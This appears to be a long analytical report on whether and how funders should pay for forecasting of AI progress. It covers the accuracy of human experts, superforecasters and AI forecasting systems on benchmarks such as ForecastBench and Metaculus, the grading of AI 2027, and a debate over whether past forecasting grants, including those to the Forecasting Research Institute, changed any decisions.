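The weight on the period before 2029 rises from 15% to 44% almost entirely because of the multipliers. Levin adapted them from the median answers to a somewhat different question in a 2024 internal survey, and he says they could be totally wrong. With multipliers of 1.5 and two thirds instead of 3 and one third, the same period would get 24%.

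He applies the weights to someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make her 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036. Before weighting, she gives up the 15 points before 2029 and gains 40% of the next 45, which is 18, so the degree is worth it. After weighting, she gives up 44 points to gain about 17. Early leverage need only be more than 1.2 times leverage in 2029–2036 to change the choice.

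### Three forecasting projects

We can apply these arguments to three AI forecasting projects: a scenario write-up like *AI 2027*, an expert panel that needs four years of resolved questions to show which members are accurate, and a two-year course for new forecasters. The sources discuss AI work in general, so applying their arguments to forecasting is our inference, and the usefulness scores below are invented. We assume a 20% chance of early arrival, meaning within three years.

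| Project | Usefulness if early | Usefulness if late | Value with equal leverage | Value with early leverage of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario write-up | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Training course | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.86 | 1.04 |
| Expert panel | 0 | 1.2 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The panel is best and the write-up is worst when leverage is equal, but the order reverses when early leverage is four. The write-up overtakes the panel once early leverage passes 2.8. A funder who gave early arrival a 50% chance would prefer the write-up even with equal leverage, so the dispute over leverage matters most to funders who think early arrival is possible but unlikely.

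A scenario write-up fits Greenblatt's case best, because a small team can finish one fairly quickly and can include current companies and politicians. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* points out that forecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened, but many questions about existential risk from AI have no clear set of such events. Scenarios can still help with these questions, since a ministry can rehearse its response to a plausible story without a reliable probability for it.

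But a scenario goes out of date quickly. *AI 2027* kept its original year after Kokotajlo's median had moved because, as Lifland later explained, changing a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work. Ord notes that the leading companies, the main technology and the balance of power between countries could all be different by 2035. If the write-up's usefulness in the late case fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the write-up would beat the panel only if early leverage exceeded 4.4. A good write-up should therefore separate the parts that depend on today's companies from those that would apply to any fast arrival.

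The training course resembles Levin's master's degree, but the comparison is too harsh if students can answer live questions while they learn, or if they would not otherwise have worked on AI. In the second case, the course mainly uses their teachers' time. Experienced forecasters who stop forecasting to teach miss the early period, when their own work might matter most. To be worthwhile, a course that takes two years of their time has to produce much better forecasters than one that takes two evenings a month.

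No amount of early leverage makes the panel valuable in the early case, because nobody can yet tell which of its members to trust. Its track record is a clear example of what Ord calls serial depth, since extra money can't make a question about 2029 resolve in 2027. The organisers could still recruit people with long records on other platforms and ask some questions that resolve within months. If that raised the panel's usefulness in the early case from 0 to 0.3, its value with early leverage of four would rise to 1.2, the same as the write-up's.

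## Which forecasting work is accurate enough and quick enough

Before making a decision, a funder needs a forecast and some reason to believe it. LEAP's panellists had from 20 November to 20 December 2025 to complete their fourth survey, but some of its questions run until 2040, so the accuracy of those forecasts may not be known in time.

| Kind of work | Time to get an answer | What its record covers so far |
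|---|---|---|
| Question platforms | Days to weeks | Many events up to about a year ahead, far fewer beyond that |
| Prize tournaments | Days once the questions exist, but months to rank the entrants | Events within the tournament, often a few months |
| Expert panels | One or two months per survey | A small number of resolved AI questions |
| In-depth scenario research | Months | Very little; the best-known graded case is *AI 2027* |
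| AI systems that forecast | Minutes | Mostly events within a few months |

If the decision is due in two weeks, only the platforms and the AI systems can produce a new forecast in time. A panel or a scenario can help only if someone commissioned it earlier and it covers the right question.

### General questions

The best evidence about short-range forecasting comes from the Good Judgment Project, the research team around Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers that identified the first superforecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Mellers and her colleagues, which found that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Using superforecasters therefore added about eight months of foresight, which is a lot for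 a ministry that plans a year at a time.

The record is much thinner after that. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* quotes Tetlock's 2015 book, which reported that experts' accuracy in his earlier research had fallen towards chance for forecasts five years ahead. Tetlock knew of no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from obvious predictions and occasional lucky hits.

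A 2023 paper on changes in world politics over 25 years looks more encouraging. The experts had a Brier score of 0.07, which is the average squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

But the paper covered slow-moving variables, and a low score is easier to get when little changes. If 7.6% of the events on a list happen, a forecaster who answers 7.6% to every question scores 0.076 × 0.924, or 0.07, without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. The result is a reason to take long-range forecasts about slow-moving subjects seriously, but a funder can learn little from it about AI.

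There is also little evidence that superforecasters beat people who know the subject. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, including superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear war or pandemics. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering within their own field, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

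Individual participants, however, were no more accurate than two simple rules, assuming that nothing changes or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend line. This is partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Still, a funder should extend the trend itself before paying for forecasts, and if it does pay, it should prioritize pooling several people's answers over recruiting superforecasters.

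### Questions about AI

Participants in the same tournament forecast AI progress poorly. They predicted results on three tests of language models and the date of an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters assigned a probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and domain experts assigned 24.6%. For the gold medal, which AI systems achieved in July 2025, the probabilities were 2.3% and 8.6%.

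Participants expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. AI forecasts haven't always underestimated progress, either. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions that found weak, inconclusive evidence of a bias towards expecting progress too fast.

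LEAP's more recent forecasts have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. In its fourth survey, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter there pointed out that the set of hard problems contained only 15, so 33% means five problems and 14% means about two. The experts erred in the direction that matters, by underestimating progress, but a miss of three problems is weak evidence of how large their error was.

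The results on other questions are similar. Several of the forecasts below come from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026), in which Benjamin Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, compares his own and other people's forecasts with what happened. Others come from a survey of 421 people, most of them fairly junior and recruited through an AI newsletter and social media, whose one-year predictions Epoch AI helped to score.

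| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | Newsletter survey: 40% | 40.7% |
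| Cybench (computer security), end of 2025 | Newsletter survey: 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | Newsletter survey: 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Newsletter survey: $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | *AI 2027*: 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | *AI 2027*: $18 billion | About $20 billion |

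The newsletter readers did well on benchmarks, which suggests that people who follow AI closely can forecast test scores a year ahead. They were too confident in their revenue forecasts. Many gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, but only 58% of their revenue ranges contained it, compared with 87% of their SWE-bench ranges.

The *AI 2027* team erred in the other direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised that estimate to about 75%. At those rates, a development the scenario placed a year ahead would take 16 to 18 months.

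The team graded its own predictions, though, and the result depends on some debatable choices. The 65% comes from averaging over categories of prediction, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75% even in the first version. Progress on coding tasks was slightly ahead of the forecast the team meant to publish, but a third behind the graph it did publish, which contained an error. Even this unusually fast scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when by Todd's account Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

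Mathematics may turn out to be the largest forecasting miss. In December 2024 the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving such a problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040. OpenAI claimed a solution to one in September 2026. Formal validation could take several years, so it is too early to score those forecasts, but very few people had expected even a credible claim by 2026.

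Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts underestimated AI progress. Progress sped up in 2024, and he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also expected benchmark scores to rise by a fixed number of points, but early in a benchmark's life they tend to multiply. A system that went from 2% to 4% may later go from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

### From test scores to arrival dates

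The evidence gives little support for adopting the transformative AI date of whoever forecast the benchmarks best. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. In the newsletter survey, people who expected human-level AI after 2030 scored very slightly better on benchmark questions than people who expected it by then, but the difference could easily have been chance.

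The missed forecasts are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because AI abilities tend to rise together. Someone who misjudged the speed-up of 2024 would get a dozen questions wrong for one reason. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, some experts treat the misses since 2022 as a single correlated error and expect forecasts to do better later. Others suspect that the usual method of good forecasters (starting from how often things have happened before and adjusting slightly) works less well in AI than reasoning from a big idea such as scaling laws, the regular improvement of AI models as companies make them larger.

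I hesitate to accept that second view. Sempere quotes Dan Luu, a writer who reviewed old predictions and found that people with one big idea generally did badly, even when the idea was right. The accurate forecasters knew their subject in depth and had learned from earlier mistakes. A funder choosing whose scenario to pay for could reasonably ask for both qualities.

Even if LEAP's experts underestimate the speed of AI progress, we don't know how to correct their conditional median of 2050 for AGI. If their dates are always three years too late, the corrected date is 2047. If everything takes half as long as they expect, the 24 years from 2026 become 12, and the corrected date is 2038. The resolved questions cover at most a few years, so we can't use them to determine which correction is right.

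The *AI 2027* grade has a similar problem. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. But Lifland and Kokotajlo expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, which moves the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Dates for transformative AI also depend on what AI does outside tests, and the newsletter survey was much less accurate on those outcomes. Its median revenue forecast was about half the actual figure, and its median forecast for the share of Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem was roughly three times the actual share. The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Accurate benchmark forecasts are therefore weaker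 evidence than they appear for a funder whose decision depends on AI's use, revenue or misuse.

### Sempere's hurdles

Sempere, drawing on early suggestions from Misha Yagudin, lists practical reasons why AI is hard for forecasters to predict. Some of them come from long time horizons. Good forecasters improve by predicting, checking and trying again, and nobody can do that many times with questions that take ten years to resolve. They may also have learned rules of thumb, such as "things change more slowly than you think", that work well for predictions about next month but could be badly wrong for 2040.

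Short track records can make a worse forecaster look better. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, there is an 82% chance that ten years will pass without one. In most decades, a forecaster who always says 0% will therefore outscore one who correctly says 2%. A funder who hires on track record alone would hire the first forecaster and not discover the mistake until a catastrophe happened.

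Forecasting questions are also hard to word precisely. Yagudin could recall at least five different definitions of human-level AGI. Even the amount of computation a dollar will buy can be hard to define. An AI company might raise a billion dollars from Microsoft and Nvidia and pay it back to them for chips and data centres, making it unclear what the computation cost. A fixed list of "leading labs" may leave out a newcomer. Sempere and his colleagues instead counted any lab that had carried out a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest, within the past two years. That definition works only if someone keeps records of training runs.

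A forecasting question can resolve too late to be useful, and its resolution can also distort the answers. A bet that AI will make everyone extremely rich pays out when money matters least to the winner, so the market price will be too low. A warning may also prevent the disaster it predicts and then look wrong. Asking for the probability of disaster if nobody acts avoids this problem, but that question never resolves if people do act.

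Money can solve some of these problems. Several overlapping questions can cover a vague idea better than one precise question, and regularly updated data on prices, model sizes and test scores would give forecasters trends to extend. Sempere also suggests tying questions to decisions, for example by asking whether a particular line of safety research will succeed, or how a foundation will later judge its own grants. He concedes that such questions may be worse for forecasting because they are harder to resolve cleanly.

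He worries most that nobody has yet thought of the right possibility. Few people working on AI safety foresaw the rise of large language models, and careful updating doesn't help someone who never considered the true answer. He doesn't conclude that scenario writing is better, because scenario writers may assume even more firmly that they know how events will unfold, with no way to notice a mistake. I think he is right, and that is a good reason for scenario writers to include predictions that can fail within a year, as *AI 2027* did.

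### Probabilities without reasons

Forecasting platforms usually publish a number and many comments of very mixed quality. In March 2024 Good Judgment published 50 superforecasters' views on the origin of COVID-19. Readers learned that the forecasters had used scientific evidence, past frequencies and the views of intelligence agencies, but not what any of these had shown. In the end, ten of the 50 disagreed with the majority, and an official could not find out whether those ten had noticed something the others had missed.

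Readers need to know forecasters' reasons even to combine their probabilities correctly. Suppose three forecasters each think there is a 70% chance that a government is hiding an outbreak, so the published median is 70%. Each would have said 50% with no evidence. If they relied on three independent sources, multiplying their three odds of 7 to 3 gives about 13 to 1, so the combined probability should be 93%. If all three read the same newspaper, it should stay at 70%.

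Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, argues in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that people who have to act want to know why something is likely and what would make it more or less likely, and that a single probability includes neither. It is more useful to researchers who study forecasting accuracy. Firms such as Good Judgment give paying clients explanations in private, so a funder can solve much of this problem by requiring explanations in the contract.

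### AI systems that forecast

De Neufville expects AI to supply those explanations cheaply. He works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, so he has an interest in their success. But he was sceptical in 2025, when he wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. By August 2026 he thought they were close.

The main comparison of AI and human forecasters is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of each overall score comes from questions that software generates from data series, such as share prices or counts of armed conflicts, and half from questions on prediction markets and similar sites. In an earlier round, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best model, GPT-4.5, a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081 (lower is better). A later update, the institute's *LLMs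 Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, give or take about a year.

AI systems may have matched superforecasters sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions. It combines several models with software that breaks up each question, searches for news and filters the results.

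"Indistinguishable" means only that the data can't rule out equal accuracy. A serious weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters, who last took part in 2024, answered different questions from today's AI systems. The institute therefore has to estimate how hard each set was, and it acknowledges that this estimate gets less reliable with time.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects strongly that the human forecasters in the comparison stopped forecasting two years ago. The firm sells superforecasters' work and so competes with the AI companies. Its earlier *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) had already warned against celebrating early. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary table in March 2026, but by April only one still did. The firm also stressed that the best AI's Brier score on market questions was then about 50% worse,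 at 0.059 against 0.039. That gap is roughly the difference between always putting 76% on the right answer and always putting 80% on it, which few ministries would notice.

I am more bothered that ForecastBench gives its forecasters the current market price along with each market question, as Dominus (2026) noticed in *The Copier Line*. By 11 August the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough resolved market questions to judge, 442 did worse than they would have done by copying the price, and none reliably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. So their parity on these questions may partly mean that both are good at not making a price that other people worked out less accurate. A health ministry's own question usually has no market price, so we can't tell from this half of the benchmark how well an AI would answer it.

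Live contests avoid some of these problems. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants. The questions included whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a cruise ship's passengers and what the price of crude oil would be. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. As Hindustan Times notes, the people who enter aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and a four-month contest doesn't test forecasts over several years.

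Metaculus also compares AI with its paid professional forecasters. Metaculus (2026) reported in February that the professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. That projection covered standard models answering a fixed prompt, and these models lag behind specialised systems like Liang's. By November, Astral Codex Ten estimated the lag at about six months.

FutureSearch, which came fifth in the cup, makes larger claims. Its co-founder Dan Schwarz predicts in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that by 2030 people will look back on today's decision-making as "complete Stone Age thinking". These are a vendor's claims, and the public evidence for them is modest. The company has bet $100,000 on the prediction market Kalshi where its AI's forecasts differed from the market price, and gained 6% in about three months. One portfolio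 over one summer is too little evidence to tell skill from luck. A developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million on the same site in seven months, which is harder to dismiss, but looking only at the site's biggest winners selects for luck as well as skill.

### The questions AI has not yet mastered

Most of this evidence comes from simple questions about whether a stated event will happen by a date a few months away. But a funder often wants to know what would happen if it acted. Astral Codex Ten reported in November that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one thing is if another happens. The institute's researchers expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test.

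Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead. In an invented example, a flu outbreak is equally likely to be severe or mild, and a ministry closes schools in 80% of severe outbreaks and 20% of mild ones. Closing schools cuts deaths by a fifth, from 1,000 to 800 in a severe outbreak and from 100 to 80 in a mild one.

expected deaths if schools close = 0.8 × 800 + 0.2 × 80 = 656

expected deaths if they stay open = 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 100 = 280

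An accurate forecaster would report more than twice as many deaths with schools closed than with them open, because schools are more likely to close in a severe outbreak. The ministry needs to compare deaths with and without closures within each kind of outbreak. An AI can work through hundreds of such combinations, and at least one company already tries something similar, but nobody has measured how well it works. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows.

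AI systems also have no demonstrated advantage in forecasting AI progress, which may be the subject this funder cares about most. Like human superforecasters, they have underestimated it. In the summer of 2026, both gave about a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. The institute's researchers said that telling an AI to assume a fast timeline doesn't fix this, because the AI raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what a fast timeline would imply.

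### When forecasts become cheap

A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch advertises forecasts that cost a few dollars and take ten minutes. At that price, there is already a serious risk that AI will make newly trained forecasters redundant for short-range questions. Schwarz has said publicly that Tom Liptay, a superforecaster at FutureSearch, isn't secure in his job in the medium term.

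At $5 a forecast, AI systems also make it easier to fund work on AI without cutting forecasts on other subjects. Suppose a foundation wants ten forecasts for a health ministry. Human forecasters would cost $100,000, plus perhaps $20,000 of staff time to choose the questions, check the answers and explain them to officials. Using an AI system would cut the total from $120,000 to $20,050, so the foundation could spend nearly $100,000 on long-range AI research and still get all ten forecasts. General forecasting still needs a budget because the staff time costs the same, but a short AI timeline is no longer a reason to cut most of that budget.

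This saving depends on AI forecasting the ministry's own questions about as well as people do, and current evidence supports that only for short horizons. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Warren Hatch of Good Judgment calls for a proper head-to-head competition between AI and human forecasters. His firm would gain from winning one, but he is right that nobody has held one. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Before paying for a three-year course for human forecasters, a funder could wait a few months for those results.

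## What past forecasting grants have changed

Funding accurate forecasts for a ministry, whether from superforecasters or AI systems, achieves nothing unless the ministry acts differently as a result. By one estimate, charitable funders close to effective altruism have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, so there should by now be some record of what it changed.

### Where the money went

By early 2024, about 1% of everything Open Philanthropy had spent had gone to forecasting, according to Tereick (2024). A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum put the forecasting fund's 2025 grants at $15.9 million. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy awarded the Forecasting Research Institute two grants totalling $10,080,000 over three years. If the commenter's total includes both grants in full, they made up nearly two thirds of it.

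The foundation also paid the institute from its separate budget for AI risk. LEAP cost $1,071,000 over two years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*. Another project, described in Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute Tripwire Capability Evaluations*, dealt with tests meant to show when an AI has become dangerous enough to need new safeguards. Two smaller grants appear in Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute Forecasting Benchmark* and Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute* (2023). (Good Ventures is a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy.)

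| Grant to the Forecasting Research Institute | Amount | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting methods, existential risk and early warning signs (two grants) | $10,080,000 | Forecasting |
| LEAP | $1,071,000 | AI risk |
| Tripwire tests | $358,850 | AI risk |
| Discussions between forecasters who disagree about AI risk | $150,000 | AI risk |
| A benchmark of AI systems' forecasting ability | $100,000 | AI risk |

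Only 14% of this money has an AI budget label, but the true share spent on AI is probably much higher. Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, says most of its funding has gone to forecasts about AI or to automating forecasting research.

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) closed its forecasting fund on 30 March 2026. Early that year, it was collecting proposals for AI tools that make forecasts or help people reason, and it planned to spend $8–10 million on them. On 25 February, it announced that it was winding the fund down and expected to support fewer of these projects. It still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI, but it gives no figure for AI's share of them.

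The projects that Coefficient Giving cut back were largely work on general forecasting. It had expected only a minority of them to deal directly with global catastrophic risks, and a tool that explains forecasts to ministers can work as well for flu as for AI.

EA Funds, which makes grants with money from many donors, has also moved towards AI. It is closing its Long-Term Future Fund and opening a Transformative AI Fund. The new fund will support forecasting, but for now it will pay for work on biosecurity and nuclear war only where they overlap with AI. This leaves one fewer source of grants for forecasting the risk of a nuclear war unrelated to AI.

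### The case for stopping

In 2026 Marcus Abramovitch, who had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year, argued in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* that charitable money should go elsewhere. The figure of nearly $100 million comes from him. He saw almost no cases where a forecast had demonstrably improved an important decision. By contrast, animal charities can point to hundreds of millions of hens freed from cages, and the Against Malaria Foundation can point to about 200,000 lives saved.

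Abramovitch thought forecasters had started with a tool they liked and then looked for problems to use it on. He suspected that funders kept paying because forecasting was fun, felt productive, and had become part of effective altruist culture. He argued that if it were really useful, most of the money would go to teams answering important questions instead of to platforms and software.

Some funders justify such grants as long shots, where a few large successes make up for many failures. Abramovitch replied that a funder who reasons this way has to stop making them when the successes don't come. An employee of Founders Pledge, which has also made forecasting grants, agreed that enthusiasm had exceeded the evidence but thought it was too early to judge, since the Forecasting Research Institute had existed for only a little over three years.

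Abramovitch's total is rough. He listed the Swift Centre, which produces forecasts, among the groups that had received millions. Someone from the centre replied that it had not and that most of its income came from clients, and Abramovitch accepted the correction. Open Philanthropy's *Mantic AI Forecasting Research*, which mainly concerns a $610,000 grant to an AI forecasting company, also mentions $200,000 for the Swift Centre to run workshops for British policymakers. But even if the true total were half what Abramovitch claimed, it would be fair to ask what the money achieved.

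His comparison with malaria nets is less fair. Another commenter pointed out that most forecasting money comes from budgets for AI and the long-term future, so if a forecasting grant were cancelled, the money would probably not go to nets.

### Checking Rosenberg's examples

Rosenberg replied that he shared many of Abramovitch's concerns, and admitted that the impact of forecasting research had been far from what he'd hoped. But he was more positive than Abramovitch about what it had achieved and gave examples, though he said many of the details were confidential.

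| Subject | What Rosenberg reports | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| AI and biological risk | Work with companies and governments affected important decisions | The published forecasts, but not the decisions |
| AI companies' safety policies | Forecasts informed rules about which safeguards a more capable AI needs | That a funder paid for work on tripwire tests, but not that any company changed a rule |
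| National security | Senior American officials took an interest in ForecastBench | The benchmark, but not the officials' interest |
| Tests of AI | The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament helped inspire a call for better tests | The call and its reference to the tournament |
| Economic policy | The institute has briefed the Congressional Budget Office and surveyed economists about AI | The survey, but no resulting policy |
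| Public debate | Major reports and newspapers cite the institute | The citations |

Only the AI testing example links a public forecast to a public decision. Participants in the tournament expected AI to reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years. The tournament also showed that progress on those benchmarks would do little to settle disagreements about AI's effects. Both findings were reasons to pay for harder and more realistic tests. Open Philanthropy then invited proposals for such tests, and Rosenberg says the institute was told that the tournament had played a role.

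Open Philanthropy records that the institute's $100,000 benchmark grant came from a call for tests of AI agents on real-world tasks. This may be the same call. If so, the best-documented effect of the institute's research is a funding call that later funded the institute. That would not be improper. However, Rosenberg doesn't show that the new tests improved anyone's later decisions, or that Open Philanthropy would not have funded them without the institute's research.

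The example suggests that a forecast can be useful without being very accurate. The tournament's participants badly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests of language models. But a funder deciding whether to replace those tests needed to know only that they would soon be too easy.

The benefit in the economic example hasn't arrived yet. Governments listen to economists, but some AI researchers think most economists greatly underestimate what AI will do. Rosenberg wants both groups to record their forecasts now, so that governments can see whom to trust before they spend billions responding to AI. This plan is sensible if the forecasts resolve before the main spending decisions. Questions that resolve in 2030 won't help if those decisions come in 2028.

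Rosenberg's public examples do not include a decision that LEAP changed. He expects the panel to identify the most accurate AI forecasters, which would be useful because typical experts and superforecasters have predicted AI progress poorly.

Rosenberg says the institute has shown its funders the details of the confidential cases and let them judge. Abramovitch offered to sign a confidentiality agreement and said what he learned might change his mind. Anyone considering a large grant could ask for the same access. Talking to the official or company that received the forecast would also help, since they know better than the forecasters what they would have done without it.

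### A higher bar for AI forecasting

One commenter replied that Rosenberg's defence would have little substance without its arguments about AI. If so, the commenter argued, the institute's forecasting should count as AI safety work and compete for funding with other work in that field.

This is largely right as a description of the evidence. The decisions Rosenberg describes are nearly all about AI. The institute's methods also work for other subjects, but he gives no public example of them improving a health or nuclear decision.

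The commenter's conclusion weakens the argument that a short timeline favours AI forecasting. Suppose $100,000 produces 2 units of value when spent on general forecasting, 5 on AI forecasting and 8 on AI safety research. AI forecasting is better than general forecasting, but the funder should choose safety research. If the funder comes to expect transformative AI sooner and doubles its estimates for both kinds of AI work, they become 10 and 16, and safety research is still the best choice. The funder has another reason to cut general forecasting, but no reason to move the money into AI forecasting.

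AI forecasting could still win if it made enough other AI spending more effective. The improvement it needs to produce to cover its cost is

improvement needed = cost of the forecasts ÷ spending they guide

The institute's two grants from the forecasting budget total $3.36 million a year. If its forecasts guide $1 billion of spending a year, they need to make that spending only 0.34% more effective to justify the grants. The figure rises to 3.4% if they guide $100 million and 34% if they guide $10 million. This assumes that the guided money does as much good per dollar as the funder's own. If a government dollar does a tenth as much good, $1 billion of government spending counts as $100 million.

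Rosenberg made a similar argument without the arithmetic. Philanthropists and governments are spending many billions of dollars on AI policy, he wrote, so it seems reasonable to spend a very small fraction of that on better information. But the value of forecasts depends on how much spending they guide, which may be far less than the total. An economist who works on the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, was confident that organisations spending more than $100 billion a year between them are interested in forecasts. She also thought the vast majority of these organisations would do nothing substantial with them.

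Abramovitch asked the institute for much the same calculation, an estimate of how much money each changed decision was worth and how much more likely the institute's forecast had made the change. Rosenberg could make these estimates privately for the confidential cases and publish only the total.

Rosenberg agreed with the commenter that funders should compare the institute's work with other AI grants, and that it isn't enough to say a forecast influenced somebody. But he thought an AI budget should have a separate category for "AI measurement", alongside governance, technical safety research and recruitment. It would cover timelines, the size of particular risks and benefits, and the likely effects of policies such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. He thought the fairest comparisons were with research groups such as Epoch AI and Our World in Data, whose benefits are also spread across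 many users.

Such work is worth funding centrally because a forecast of AI's biological risks could help twenty organisations, none of which would pay for it alone. But a separate budget for measurement could protect weak projects from being compared with safety research, a comparison Rosenberg had just accepted. It would be safer to let measurement projects compete for money in the general AI budget and to count their benefits to every organisation that uses them.

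Coefficient Giving's decision to close its forecasting fund has moved grants in that direction. One commenter expected the change to make forecasting grants more useful, because each would have to meet the standards of the fund that pays for it. But a better forecasting method might help the health, animal welfare and AI funds a little each without being a priority for any of them.

### The lack of successes outside AI

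Another commenter suggested that Rosenberg's examples might centre on AI because it has attracted most of the interest, rather than because forecasting works only for AI. Leaders of organisations in other fields may have given very little thought to which forecasts would help them, and may not know whom to ask.

A funder could test this cheaply by paying someone to help ten such leaders look for forecasts that would change a decision. If they found several, the shortage of successes would probably be due to a shortage of good questions. If they tried hard and found none, Abramovitch's view would look much stronger.

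Economics already has at least one practical use for forecasts, which is planning experiments. Researchers have to guess the size of an effect in advance because smaller effects take more participants to detect. The economist from the Social Science Prediction Platform says she would no longer run an experiment without forecasts of the effect size. In her team's data, averaging people's forecasts cut the mean squared error by about 60%, and further adjustments cut the remaining error by about 60%, for a total reduction of about 84%.

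This can save a lot of money. Under the usual statistical standards, a trial with two equal groups needs about 3,140 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, but only about 785 for an effect of 0.2. If forecasters persuade a team to expect 0.2 and are right, the team can run the trial with a quarter of the participants. If the effect is actually 0.1, the smaller trial will miss it about seven times in ten.

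Forecasting may also have had a success in animal welfare. One commenter thought that research into the difficulty of making cultured meat had plausibly led funders to spend millions of dollars better, since they had good alternatives such as campaigns against cages. Another was less sure that the research had moved people's views in the right direction.

The Founders Pledge employee had investigated a grant to start a forecasting practice at an international security think tank. Almost everyone he interviewed valued the process of writing useful questions, finding out where colleagues disagreed and breaking an argument into parts, and treated the forecasts themselves as something like a side effect. He also knew of no important institution that would respond differently to a 63% forecast and a 65% one, so he saw little point in paying for more precise forecasts.

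If those interviews are typical, an institution will lose some of the benefit when it replaces its forecasters with software that returns a probability in ten minutes. A funder might do better to pay for staff who help officials choose and discuss the questions, whether people or software make the forecasts.

The economist knew of no randomised trial of whether forecasts improve decisions, but she was working on one, which may provide better evidence.

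### Influence and benefit

The case that forecasting has changed behaviour is strongest for forecasts of AI timelines. Habryka guessed in 2024 that these forecasts had shifted more altruistic money than any other research in the preceding few years. Rosenberg says that 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, uses timeline forecasts in its advice, and that a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, informs much of the company's policy work.

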